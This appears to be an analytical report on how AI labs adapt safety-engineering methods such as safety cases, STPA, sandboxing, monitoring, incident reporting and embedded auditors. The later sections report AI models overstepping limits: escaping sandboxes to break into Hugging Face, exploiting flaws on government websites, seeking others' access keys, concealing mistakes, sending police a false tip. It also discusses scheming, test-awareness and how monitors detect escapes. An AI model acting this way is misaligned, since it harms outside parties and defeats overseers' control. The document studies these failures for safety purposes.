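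The warnings are also subject to selection, because experts often object to projects that later succeed, and few people collect those objections. The letter to Rush is therefore weaker evidence about expert warnings in general than it seems in hindsight. A scale model that implodes 1,000 metres short of its target depth is much stronger evidence, because it would be alarming whatever happened later.

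The cases are still useful for questions that don't depend on how often accidents happen. A single accident can disprove the claim that understanding a safeguard makes it safe to remove, or that software is safe because it has run for years without hurting anyone. The Therac-20's blown fuses also show that a working safeguard can make the system behind it look better than it is.

To estimate how often removing a safeguard goes wrong, researchers would have to choose their cases before they knew the outcomes. For example, they could list every requirement that a standards body relaxed over 20 years and then count the accidents and near misses that followed. This would miss cases like OceanGate's, where the company gave up a safeguard without asking any standards body.

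## Does older safety engineering fit AI systems?

AECL, Moisseiff and OceanGate gave up safeguards from their own trades, but AI labs have to ask whether safeguards from other trades suit their technology at all. In October 2026 a former OpenAI safety lead said that releases of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) should have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", like nuclear power plants (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). This comparison is open to doubt because nuclear engineers' methods rely on facts about reactors that may not be true of AI models.

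### Reasons to start afresh

An engineer who tests a safety valve knows it should open above a certain pressure. Nobody can write a comparable specification for a model that people use for legal advice, computer code and bedtime stories. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that such a model has too many uses for anyone to assess its overall risk. Developers also can't predict a model's behaviour from its design, because the design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". Unlike a valve, a model can therefore develop abilities that nobody planned. For example, a model that gets better at writing code may also get better at breaking into computers.

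Engineers also don't have failure rates for models, as they do for pumps and relays. An airliner is very unlikely to lose both engines as long as they fail for unrelated reasons. A model's mistakes come from its training, so a question that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Using a second copy to check the first therefore adds much less safety than a second engine does, and so does adding layers of redundancy that are all built on one model.

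AI systems also change quickly. The FAA wanted 250,000 hours of experience with an engine type before it let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from an airport. A popular AI model can accumulate that much use very quickly, but that record covers only one version, and the next may have new abilities and faults.

Finally, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which a bridge in a wind tunnel cannot do. If it does, even 30,000 clean test runs would reveal little about how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. This is the most serious objection because it casts doubt on the evidence that people would use to answer the others.

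### What safety engineers reply

Khlaaf points out that ordinary software has no random failure rates either. A bug is systematic, meaning the same conditions will trigger it until somebody changes the design. AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion for the Therac-25 shows what can happen when engineers assign a number to software failure anyway. Engineers who build safety-critical software mostly follow standards that require more rigorous methods for more dangerous functions. On this view, the lack of failure rates rules out methods designed for hardware, but much of safety engineering still applies.

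To address the missing specification, Khlaaf borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. It describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Aviation authorities likewise approve particular aircraft designs rather than vehicles in general. In the same way, a hospital could assess a model for summarising patients' notes without first deciding whether it is safe for everything else.

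This is good advice for the hospital. It helps the lab less, because the lab sells the same model to all kinds of customers and may face dangers during training, before the model has any customers.

Long (2026), a PhD student in the University of York's safety assurance community, is sceptical that older safety engineering fits AI systems in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system, usually around the parts the designer controls. If they draw it too narrowly, they overlook risks they are responsible for, and if too widely, they have to answer for things they can't control. They then specify the environment, and usually consider intended use rather than deliberate attack.

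Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI system immediately runs into the unsolved scientific problems that agent foundations researchers study. For example, an agent that can write programs and rent computers might extend its reach beyond any boundary its designers drew. Khlaaf and Long can both be right, since it is much easier to draw a boundary around a model with one narrow job than around an agent with broad access.

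### What does not transfer

Khlaaf accepts that even methods from software safety have two major limitations when people apply them to AI.

One difficulty is deciding how much risk of a particular harm is tolerable, because nobody can quantify failures that are new and unpredictable. Suppose the operators of a chemical plant will tolerate one explosion in 10,000 years, and the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years. The emergency shutdown system may then fail at most once in every 1,000 emergencies. Engineers turn requirements like this into a safety integrity level, which specifies how reliable the system has to be. A lab that wants to do the same for a model's safeguards would need to know how often dangerous situations arise and how often the safeguards fail in them.

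The other limitation concerns how engineers gain confidence in a program, which they can do by analysing its code without running it, proving mathematically that it meets its specification, or testing it comprehensively. Khlaaf wrote in March 2023 that these techniques did not carry over to machine-learning models and that equivalents were missing or unfinished. The techniques still work on the ordinary software around a model, and that software can also be dangerous. Khlaaf cites a case in which a numerical error in such software caused uncontrolled acceleration.

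*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety integrity levels to the capability levels in the frontier safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two are only partly alike, because a capability level describes what a model can do, while a safety integrity level specifies how reliably a safeguard must work. A lab may know that its model has reached a dangerous capability level without knowing how often its safeguards will fail.

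Borrowed vocabulary can also make a lab's methods look more thorough than they are. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company's approach is informed by risk management standards, including ISO 42001. Khlaaf warns that people often confuse such standards, which help an organisation manage its risks in general, with a risk assessment, which is a systematic search for the ways a particular system could do harm. Following ISO 42001 is therefore not evidence that a lab has done a good hazard analysis.

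### How AI safety cases depart from the original

AI labs have discussed the safety case more than any other borrowed method. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965, and industries from offshore oil to healthcare followed. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think their systems are safe enough. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), sorted the possible arguments into four categories, including the argument that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe. Both papers cited the method's use in older industries as a reason to adopt it.

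Feakins and colleagues at York think AI researchers have adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. If they are right, the record of safety cases in nuclear power or aviation is no argument for the AI version.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers start safety cases too late. Engineers start a safety case when they start designing and keep it up to date until the system is scrapped. AI researchers mostly write about the decision to release a finished model, and argue that it is safe because tests have found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For a model, the earlier decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to try a new architecture that makes the model's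 reasoning harder to read.

They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published example claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites test results as support, with no argument connecting the two. A low score supports that claim only if the test was hard enough and the model performed as well as it could, and a reviewer would want to examine both assumptions.

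The definition of harm is another problem. Clymer and colleagues restrict their framework to catastrophes that cause "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths". Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with badly specified goals becomes a hazard only once the expected damage passes that threshold. An engineer would record the hazard first and then assess how severe it could be.

Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" is less convincing. Clymer and colleagues briefly suggest that reviewers should read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues respond that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases rather than accompany them. But the ministry's decision about military equipment is itself inherited practice. To judge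 whether an AI lab should follow it, people would need to know the ministry's reasons and whether they apply to AI.

The safety case has spread from one industry to another, which shows that regulators and companies like it but is only weak evidence that it prevents accidents. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that a badly done safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company already planned to do.

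### The worked example

To show what they want instead, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which about three quarters of British military aircraft had in their safety cases by 2014. At the top is the goal that the AI system does not lead to a catastrophe. Below it are two events that could cause one:

- **Weapons capability:** the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
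- **Deceptive alignment:** the model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

Under each event, the diagram lists controls for development, deployment and post-deployment, and connects each one to data or results that support it. A reader can start from the top goal and trace what each part of the argument depends on.

They also go through the weapons hazard step by step. The model can help with weapons because its training data contain relevant information, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its answers so that it refuses dangerous requests. This doesn't fully work, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Some risk remains, and the ratings may have made the model more sycophantic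 (inclined to tell people what they want to hear). A named risk owner has to decide whether to accept this or spend more on reducing it.

For deception, the paper cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that used deliberative alignment to reduce the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A developer could treat the remaining scheming as residual risk. But these rates were measured in tests, and they apply to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there. The developer can state that assumption in the diagram, but stating it doesn't make it more likely to be true.

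Extreme harms are a problem for the method too. Feakins and colleagues note that if risk is probability times severity, even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. They turn to the British rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a developer stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But no effort is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so someone first has to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and people disagree widely about that value.

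The example draws its evidence from many published studies rather than from one real system. It is a template for organising an argument, and no lab could use it to prove that its model is safe.

### A hazard analysis that needs no failure rates

A safety case can cover only the hazards that somebody has thought of. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observes that labs' published frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method for finding hazards.

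Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is such a method, and Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, co-wrote its handbook. Analysts use STPA to study how people and machines control a process, and how a command could become dangerous even if every component works, whereas older methods focus on which component might break. On the Therac-25, for instance, the command to turn on the beam was safe or lethal depending on whether the machine was set up correctly for it.

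The analysis has four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each process and what feedback those controllers get. Next, they ask whether each command could cause harm if a controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong situation or at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each of these mistakes could happen.

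Mylius applied this to a hypothetical AI agent that does research inside a lab and might send the lab's secret code to outsiders. His map included the developers, the human auditor and the monitoring programs as well as the agent. One of the commands was to shut the agent down. The responsible team might not give it when code is leaking, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or keep the agent off long after fixing the problem. Testing the model alone would not reveal any of these mistakes.

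He concludes that STPA can identify causes of harm that unstructured methods may miss, and recommends it as a supplement to labs' existing tests and capability thresholds. He also thinks AI models could do part of the work, because the procedure is so regular. Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its own services. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented.

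For AI, however, Mylius demonstrates STPA on one scenario and examines four of the possible mistakes more closely. A better test would give the same system to two teams, one using STPA and the other holding a workshop, and compare what they find. Analysts also can't use STPA to estimate how likely a hazard is. Its advantage is that it treats the model as one part of a larger system, so analysts can use it without understanding how the model works inside.

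### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI has moved some way towards the engineers' position. In August 2026 it put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold until it had more evidence of alignment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

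OpenAI says this documentation would ideally amount to a safety case. But it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings new and unplanned complexity. In effect, OpenAI accepts one of the main reasons for starting from scratch but still wants to use safety cases.

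The guidelines cover training, isolation and monitoring. A Chinese news report, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the main requirements:

- Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run.
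- Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.
- Staff track whether models recognise that they are in a test and change their behaviour.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, the company activates a plan to pause all affected runs.

These rules address the York complaint about timing, since they apply during training rather than only before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, likewise arranges its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. The dissent report also serves many of the purposes of the risk case that Feakins and colleagues reject.

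However, OpenAI employees hold the vetoes, and OceanGate showed that an internal refusal achieves little if the chief executive can dismiss whoever refuses. The guidelines partly address this by giving auditors enough access to check the argument, but how much that access means in practice depends on the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. OpenAI had just dismissed all three, including Wang, who had co-led its safety case programme. They say they acted within the company's norms, and fear that their dismissal will discourage others from working openly with outside experts.

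### The danger of false assurance

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that companies will produce high-assurance safety cases. As Mylius summarises the argument, they would struggle to make their systems secure enough and to deal with the risk of scheming. Greenblatt also thinks that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking, and would rather have them collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, and that Greenblatt's criticism resembles their own warnings about paper safety. This is a fair answer to the worry about biased thinking, but it doesn't help if nobody can obtain the necessary evidence.

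In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) goes further, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under great pressure to let development continue. He expects labs would then carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". He also objects that a rule about releases does nothing about other dangers, such as theft of a lab's research.

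A bad safety case could be worse than none if it persuades people to relax other precautions. But a lab without one still has to decide whether to continue, and it will rely on assumptions that outsiders can't examine. Even a weak written case is useful if the lab stops when the argument fails, as OpenAI's guidelines would require, because critics can find the weakness. If the lab goes ahead regardless, the document mainly protects it from blame, like the checklist cards on building sites.

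### Which practices depend on the old technology

Instead of accepting or rejecting safety engineering as a whole, a lab can ask what each practice needs in order to work.

| Practice | What it needs | Fit with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying component failure rates | Parts that fail at random and for unrelated reasons | Poor for models, good for power supplies and other hardware |
| Numerical reliability targets | Known rates of danger and of safeguard failure | Poor at present |
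| Proof that a program meets its specification | A full specification and a design that determines behaviour | Poor for models, useful for the software around them |
| Approval based on years of service | A design that stays the same | Partial, since each version needs its own record |
| Isolation and interlocks | A barrier that works whatever the model does | Good, if the model cannot get round the barrier |
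| STPA | A map of who controls what | Good for the system around the model |
| Independent review | Reviewers with access and the power to object | Good |
| Incident reporting | People who notice failures and report them | Good |
| Written arguments for change | Someone who has to give reasons | Good |

The last three practices depend least on the technology because they protect against human failings. Condron, for example, deferred to Moisseiff on the Tacoma deck because of Moisseiff's reputation. AI researchers can be just as deferential, overconfident or short of money, so they equally need a reviewer whom the lab can't dismiss.

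Incident reporting might work better for AI than it did for medical machines. AECL told the hospital in Tyler that it knew of no other overdoses, and the hospital could not check. A lab can record everything its agents do, and OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof records of training, testing and internal use. They also call for the company to publish its findings after serious incidents and to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. Other labs could then look for the same fault in their own models, as the Chicago physicist did with the Therac-20.

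A lab can make a written case for changing a safety practice without knowing failure rates. For example, a lab that wants to give its isolated agents internet access can write down what the isolation was protecting against, what will protect against it now, and what result would make the lab cut the connection again. If nobody can name such a result, the lab has no agreed way to find out that it was wrong.

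## How AI labs have treated precautions taken from engineering and computer security

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Engineers and computer security specialists have long guarded against accidents of this kind by isolating dangerous things, watching them continuously, reporting failures to others who might suffer the same ones, and letting outsiders examine the safeguards. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, knew of all four precautions but had applied them unevenly.

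### Isolation

Security researchers study hostile programs in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a program should not be able to reach anything important. Sandboxes suit AI models well because they limit damage even when no one has predicted what the model will do.

The first large language models had no internet connection because they learned from a fixed collection of text and could only produce more text. Labs removed this protection as they gave models tools for running code and browsing the web. OpenAI used sandboxes for some of its training and tests, but it also let frontier models use the internet during training. Nobody had planned the early isolation as a precaution, so labs probably never had to argue for ending it.

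After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused every research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how staff then reviewed these jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. They added barriers designed so that a model that broke through one would not automatically reach the internet. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

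Despite the new barriers, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. In late October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer let frontier models go online during training at all. Under the rules OpenAI published in November, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and the company can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI thus deliberately restored the isolation during training that it had earlier dropped without much thought.

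Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet instead of isolated, and that several models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Claude's instructions had described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, all in tests built by the same partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

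Anthropic's own sandbox did better. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it reviewed recent tests and found no case in which a model broke through this sandbox to outside systems it was not supposed to reach. It did find that staff had made mistakes in setting up sandboxes, and that models had made use of those mistakes. The problem was therefore less the sandbox itself than how staff had set it up. A lab can check the setup with little effort by trying to reach an outside website from inside the sandbox before each test.

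In other tests the connection was deliberate. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies, and in some cases Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands.

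Anthropic probably wanted realistic tests, since customers use Claude on real websites, but live internet access meant relying on Claude to respect any limits it met. The company called the impact minimal but still suspended that access for all its internal evaluations. If those tests had never run offline before, isolation was a new precaution for them. Outside pressure may help keep the access suspended. IANS reports that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

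### Continuous monitoring

A barrier can fail without anyone noticing, which is why power stations have control rooms and why security teams watch their networks for intruders. If a model escapes its sandbox, monitoring gives people a chance to stop it before it gets far.

OpenAI already monitored some of its models before July, including their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. It focused on its employees' use of frontier models and on frontier training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every test in which a model used tools. It was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

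Concentrating an expensive precaution on the most dangerous work makes sense only if people can tell which work that is. OpenAI was running the test to find out how good the model was at attacking computers, so it had decided how closely to watch the model before it had the information that decision depended on. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor quoted in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), similarly criticises OpenAI for relying on a single assessment at the start of the test. He says a long task can create new risks as it goes on, and staff should reassess it each time the model gains new abilities.

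Some warnings did reach OpenAI's staff. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) give the sequence:

- **Late May:** an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they were not allowed to.
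- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert about suspicious activity by agents. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
- **19 July:** another internal tool raised an alert at OpenAI.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

In May, agents were seen on the internet during a test that was supposed to be offline, which meant the isolation had already failed. This was a near miss of the kind that the FAA used to track engine reliability, but OpenAI let the testing continue. It concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Warnings do look clearer afterwards, and staff who see many harmless alerts learn to ignore them, but this observation was more than an ambiguous alert.

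OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models use tools. Simple detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff would now have to justify continuing a test like the one in June, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it.

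OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models do, so a job that needs 1,000 chips to run a model would need roughly 200 more. This extra computing gives a lab a strong incentive to exempt work that looks harmless, although OpenAI has not named it as the reason for the earlier gap.

Even with the 35-second halt, a serious incident could last about an hour if the alert and the decision each take the full 30 minutes. An expert quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) says the agents took under 13 hours to go from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrative control of several clusters of machines. A response that took an hour would still have prevented much of the damage, but faster models will leave less time. If a model reaches the internet, the automatic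 stop takes effect without waiting for a human decision.

Anthropic has also moved towards automatic intervention. Its new detector looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Before July, OpenAI had adapted monitoring by limiting it to the work that seemed most dangerous. The wider coverage exceeds what the company had before, so "restored" is only loosely accurate.

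### Incident reporting

In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., six weeks after another airline's crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. That crew's airline had warned only its own pilots. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report close calls to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons so that others can fix a fault before it hurts them too.

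AI labs had no comparable system for disclosing incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) that the industry had no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. Each company decided for itself what to publish. Hugging Face, the victim of the July incident, was the first to tell the public about it. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer before discovering that OpenAI itself was responsible.

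After OpenAI made its statement, reporting worked roughly as it does in aviation. Nine days later, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found intrusions by its models. Meta made a similar disclosure within weeks. The timing suggests that OpenAI's statement prompted the others to search their records. If OpenAI had published what its staff saw in May, those searches might have started two months earlier.

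On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. In one, models had uploaded data to public websites without asking the user. In others, they had tried to conceal mistakes or looked for other people's access keys. Some of these may have seemed minor at the time, but when a company waits eleven months to describe a minor incident, everyone else loses the chance to learn early from a failure that did little harm.

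OpenAI announced a new procedure on the same day. Any employee may flag a case, and the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve third parties take longer and have no comparable target. These cases, which would include the Hugging Face incident, matter most to outsiders. Some delay is reasonable, because describing a flaw before anyone has repaired it may help attackers. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice while it is still investigating.

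Incident reporting depends on monitoring, and Anthropic's October disclosure shows that detecting an incident can take longer than reporting it. In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip did no known harm, since it had ended up in spam.

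AI labs went without this precaution for most of their short history, and it remains voluntary. Pilots who report to NASA get some protection from penalties, while AI companies that report an incident may attract investigators. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI to demand more details about Hugging Face, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. Such demands can reveal facts a company would rather withhold, but they may also make other companies slower to report incidents.

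### Independent examination

Banks have government examiners and public companies have auditors because people who profit from a risk tend to judge it leniently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and considered the top two not yet feasible.

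The labs have since given outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, now had much the same access as Anthropic's own staff. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the confidential material and report their conclusions. It can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

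OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is comparable, but bank examiners have more authority because they work for the government, can require changes, and stay whether or not the bank approves. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any power METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they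 examine, but that rule would not address social ties.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake in a partnership may be reluctant to publish a damaging finding.

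METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers have to take its judgment on trust.

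METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported its claim that one kind of catastrophic risk was very low. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

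In the most important of these reviews, which appeared on 20 October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

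If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe so far is very little evidence that the safeguards work. The Therac-20's hardware made its faulty software look safe, and a model's limited abilities can likewise make weak safeguards look adequate. The protection from limited abilities shrinks as models become more capable, so unchanged safeguards become less adequate.

The public learned the less reassuring reason for Anthropic's conclusion only because METR had access. The labs have adapted independent examination by letting outside reviewers work inside the company, as bank examiners do, but these reviewers lack bank examiners' legal powers.

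### Argued away or left out

In the July test, OpenAI deliberately reduced one safeguard, the protections that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, as Axios reported at the time in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it did so to test the risks fully. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a test can't measure the worst a model can do if the model refuses to try.

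But once those protections were off, people outside depended much more on the sandbox. OpenAI knew what it had removed and had a substitute, which meets two of the conditions for safely relaxing a precaution. It did not make sure the substitute was working, although its staff had seen signs in May that it was not. AECL made a similar mistake when it removed interlocks and relied on software it had not properly tested.

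The other gaps had much less to do with argument. OpenAI's monitoring missed the model because of a general rule about priorities and a poor estimate of one model's ability. Anthropic's test environment was online because two organisations misunderstood each other. The labs did without regular incident reporting and embedded examiners until 2026, though nobody seems to have made a case against either. Outsiders examined the labs' work before then, as when METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, but they did not work inside the company. Chesterton's advice would not have helped much here, since it applies to people who propose to remove a fence. A hazard analysis before each test would have been more useful, because the people doing it have to work out which protections ought to be there and who has checked them.

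OpenAI acknowledged that it had not extended to these tests the safeguards it uses for models available to the public. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes the company's view, based on later testing, that those safeguards would have prevented the incident. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI also ran an automatic review system over records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI did this testing itself, after it knew what to look for. The results reassure its customers, but they also embarrass the company because they mean it protected its products better than its own experiments.

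The difference may come from an older habit among software companies, which concentrate their checks on release because a faulty program on a developer's machine usually hurts nobody. But an agent that can act on other people's computers can do harm while it is still being tested. If this habit does explain the difference, OpenAI neglected some inherited precautions partly because it was following another inherited practice that no longer fitted.

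### What the labs could have foreseen

The labs' main defence is that nobody could have anticipated every new hazard. "For AI, you should expect the unexpected," Pachocki said. Chen said that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected, but he conceded that the company could have done some things better internally.

The defence is partly persuasive. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools did not work. Engineers of boilers and bridges never had to deal with a product that learned to look for gaps in its own enclosure. It would also have been hard to predict that a small model would offer the police false evidence about a killing.

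However, isolation and monitoring are useful because they do not require anyone to predict the details. A test with no internet connection would have kept the false tip from reaching the police, whatever made Claude write it. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts have said basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. The general danger was also already known. In 2023 the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised labs to commit to specific safeguards at each level of risk and to be prepared to pause development if those safeguards were not in place.

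The defence is weakest for the weeks between late May and July. By then OpenAI's staff had watched its agents get online, so the company did not have to foresee that they might.

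## How AI labs have revised their own safety commitments

AI labs borrowed isolation and monitoring from other fields, but they wrote their frontier safety frameworks themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. By December 2025, twelve companies had such a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had set conditions for halting a release, and eight had set conditions for halting development.

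These frameworks are a very young tradition. Their reasons are on record, and some of the people who wrote them can still explain them, so nobody has to guess a rule's purpose the way Levi had to guess the onion's. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both changed central parts of their frameworks within three years, so knowing a rule's purpose was not enough to protect it.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

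In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes Anthropic's original policy as a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain dangerous capability, Anthropic had to have a matching safeguard in place or pause. Version 2.2, which METR examined in December 2025, still paired each "Capability Threshold" with "Required Safeguards". One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

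In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety thresholds, though it can still choose to pause. Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks of its models. METR has publicly criticised these reports, and they do not oblige the company to pause.

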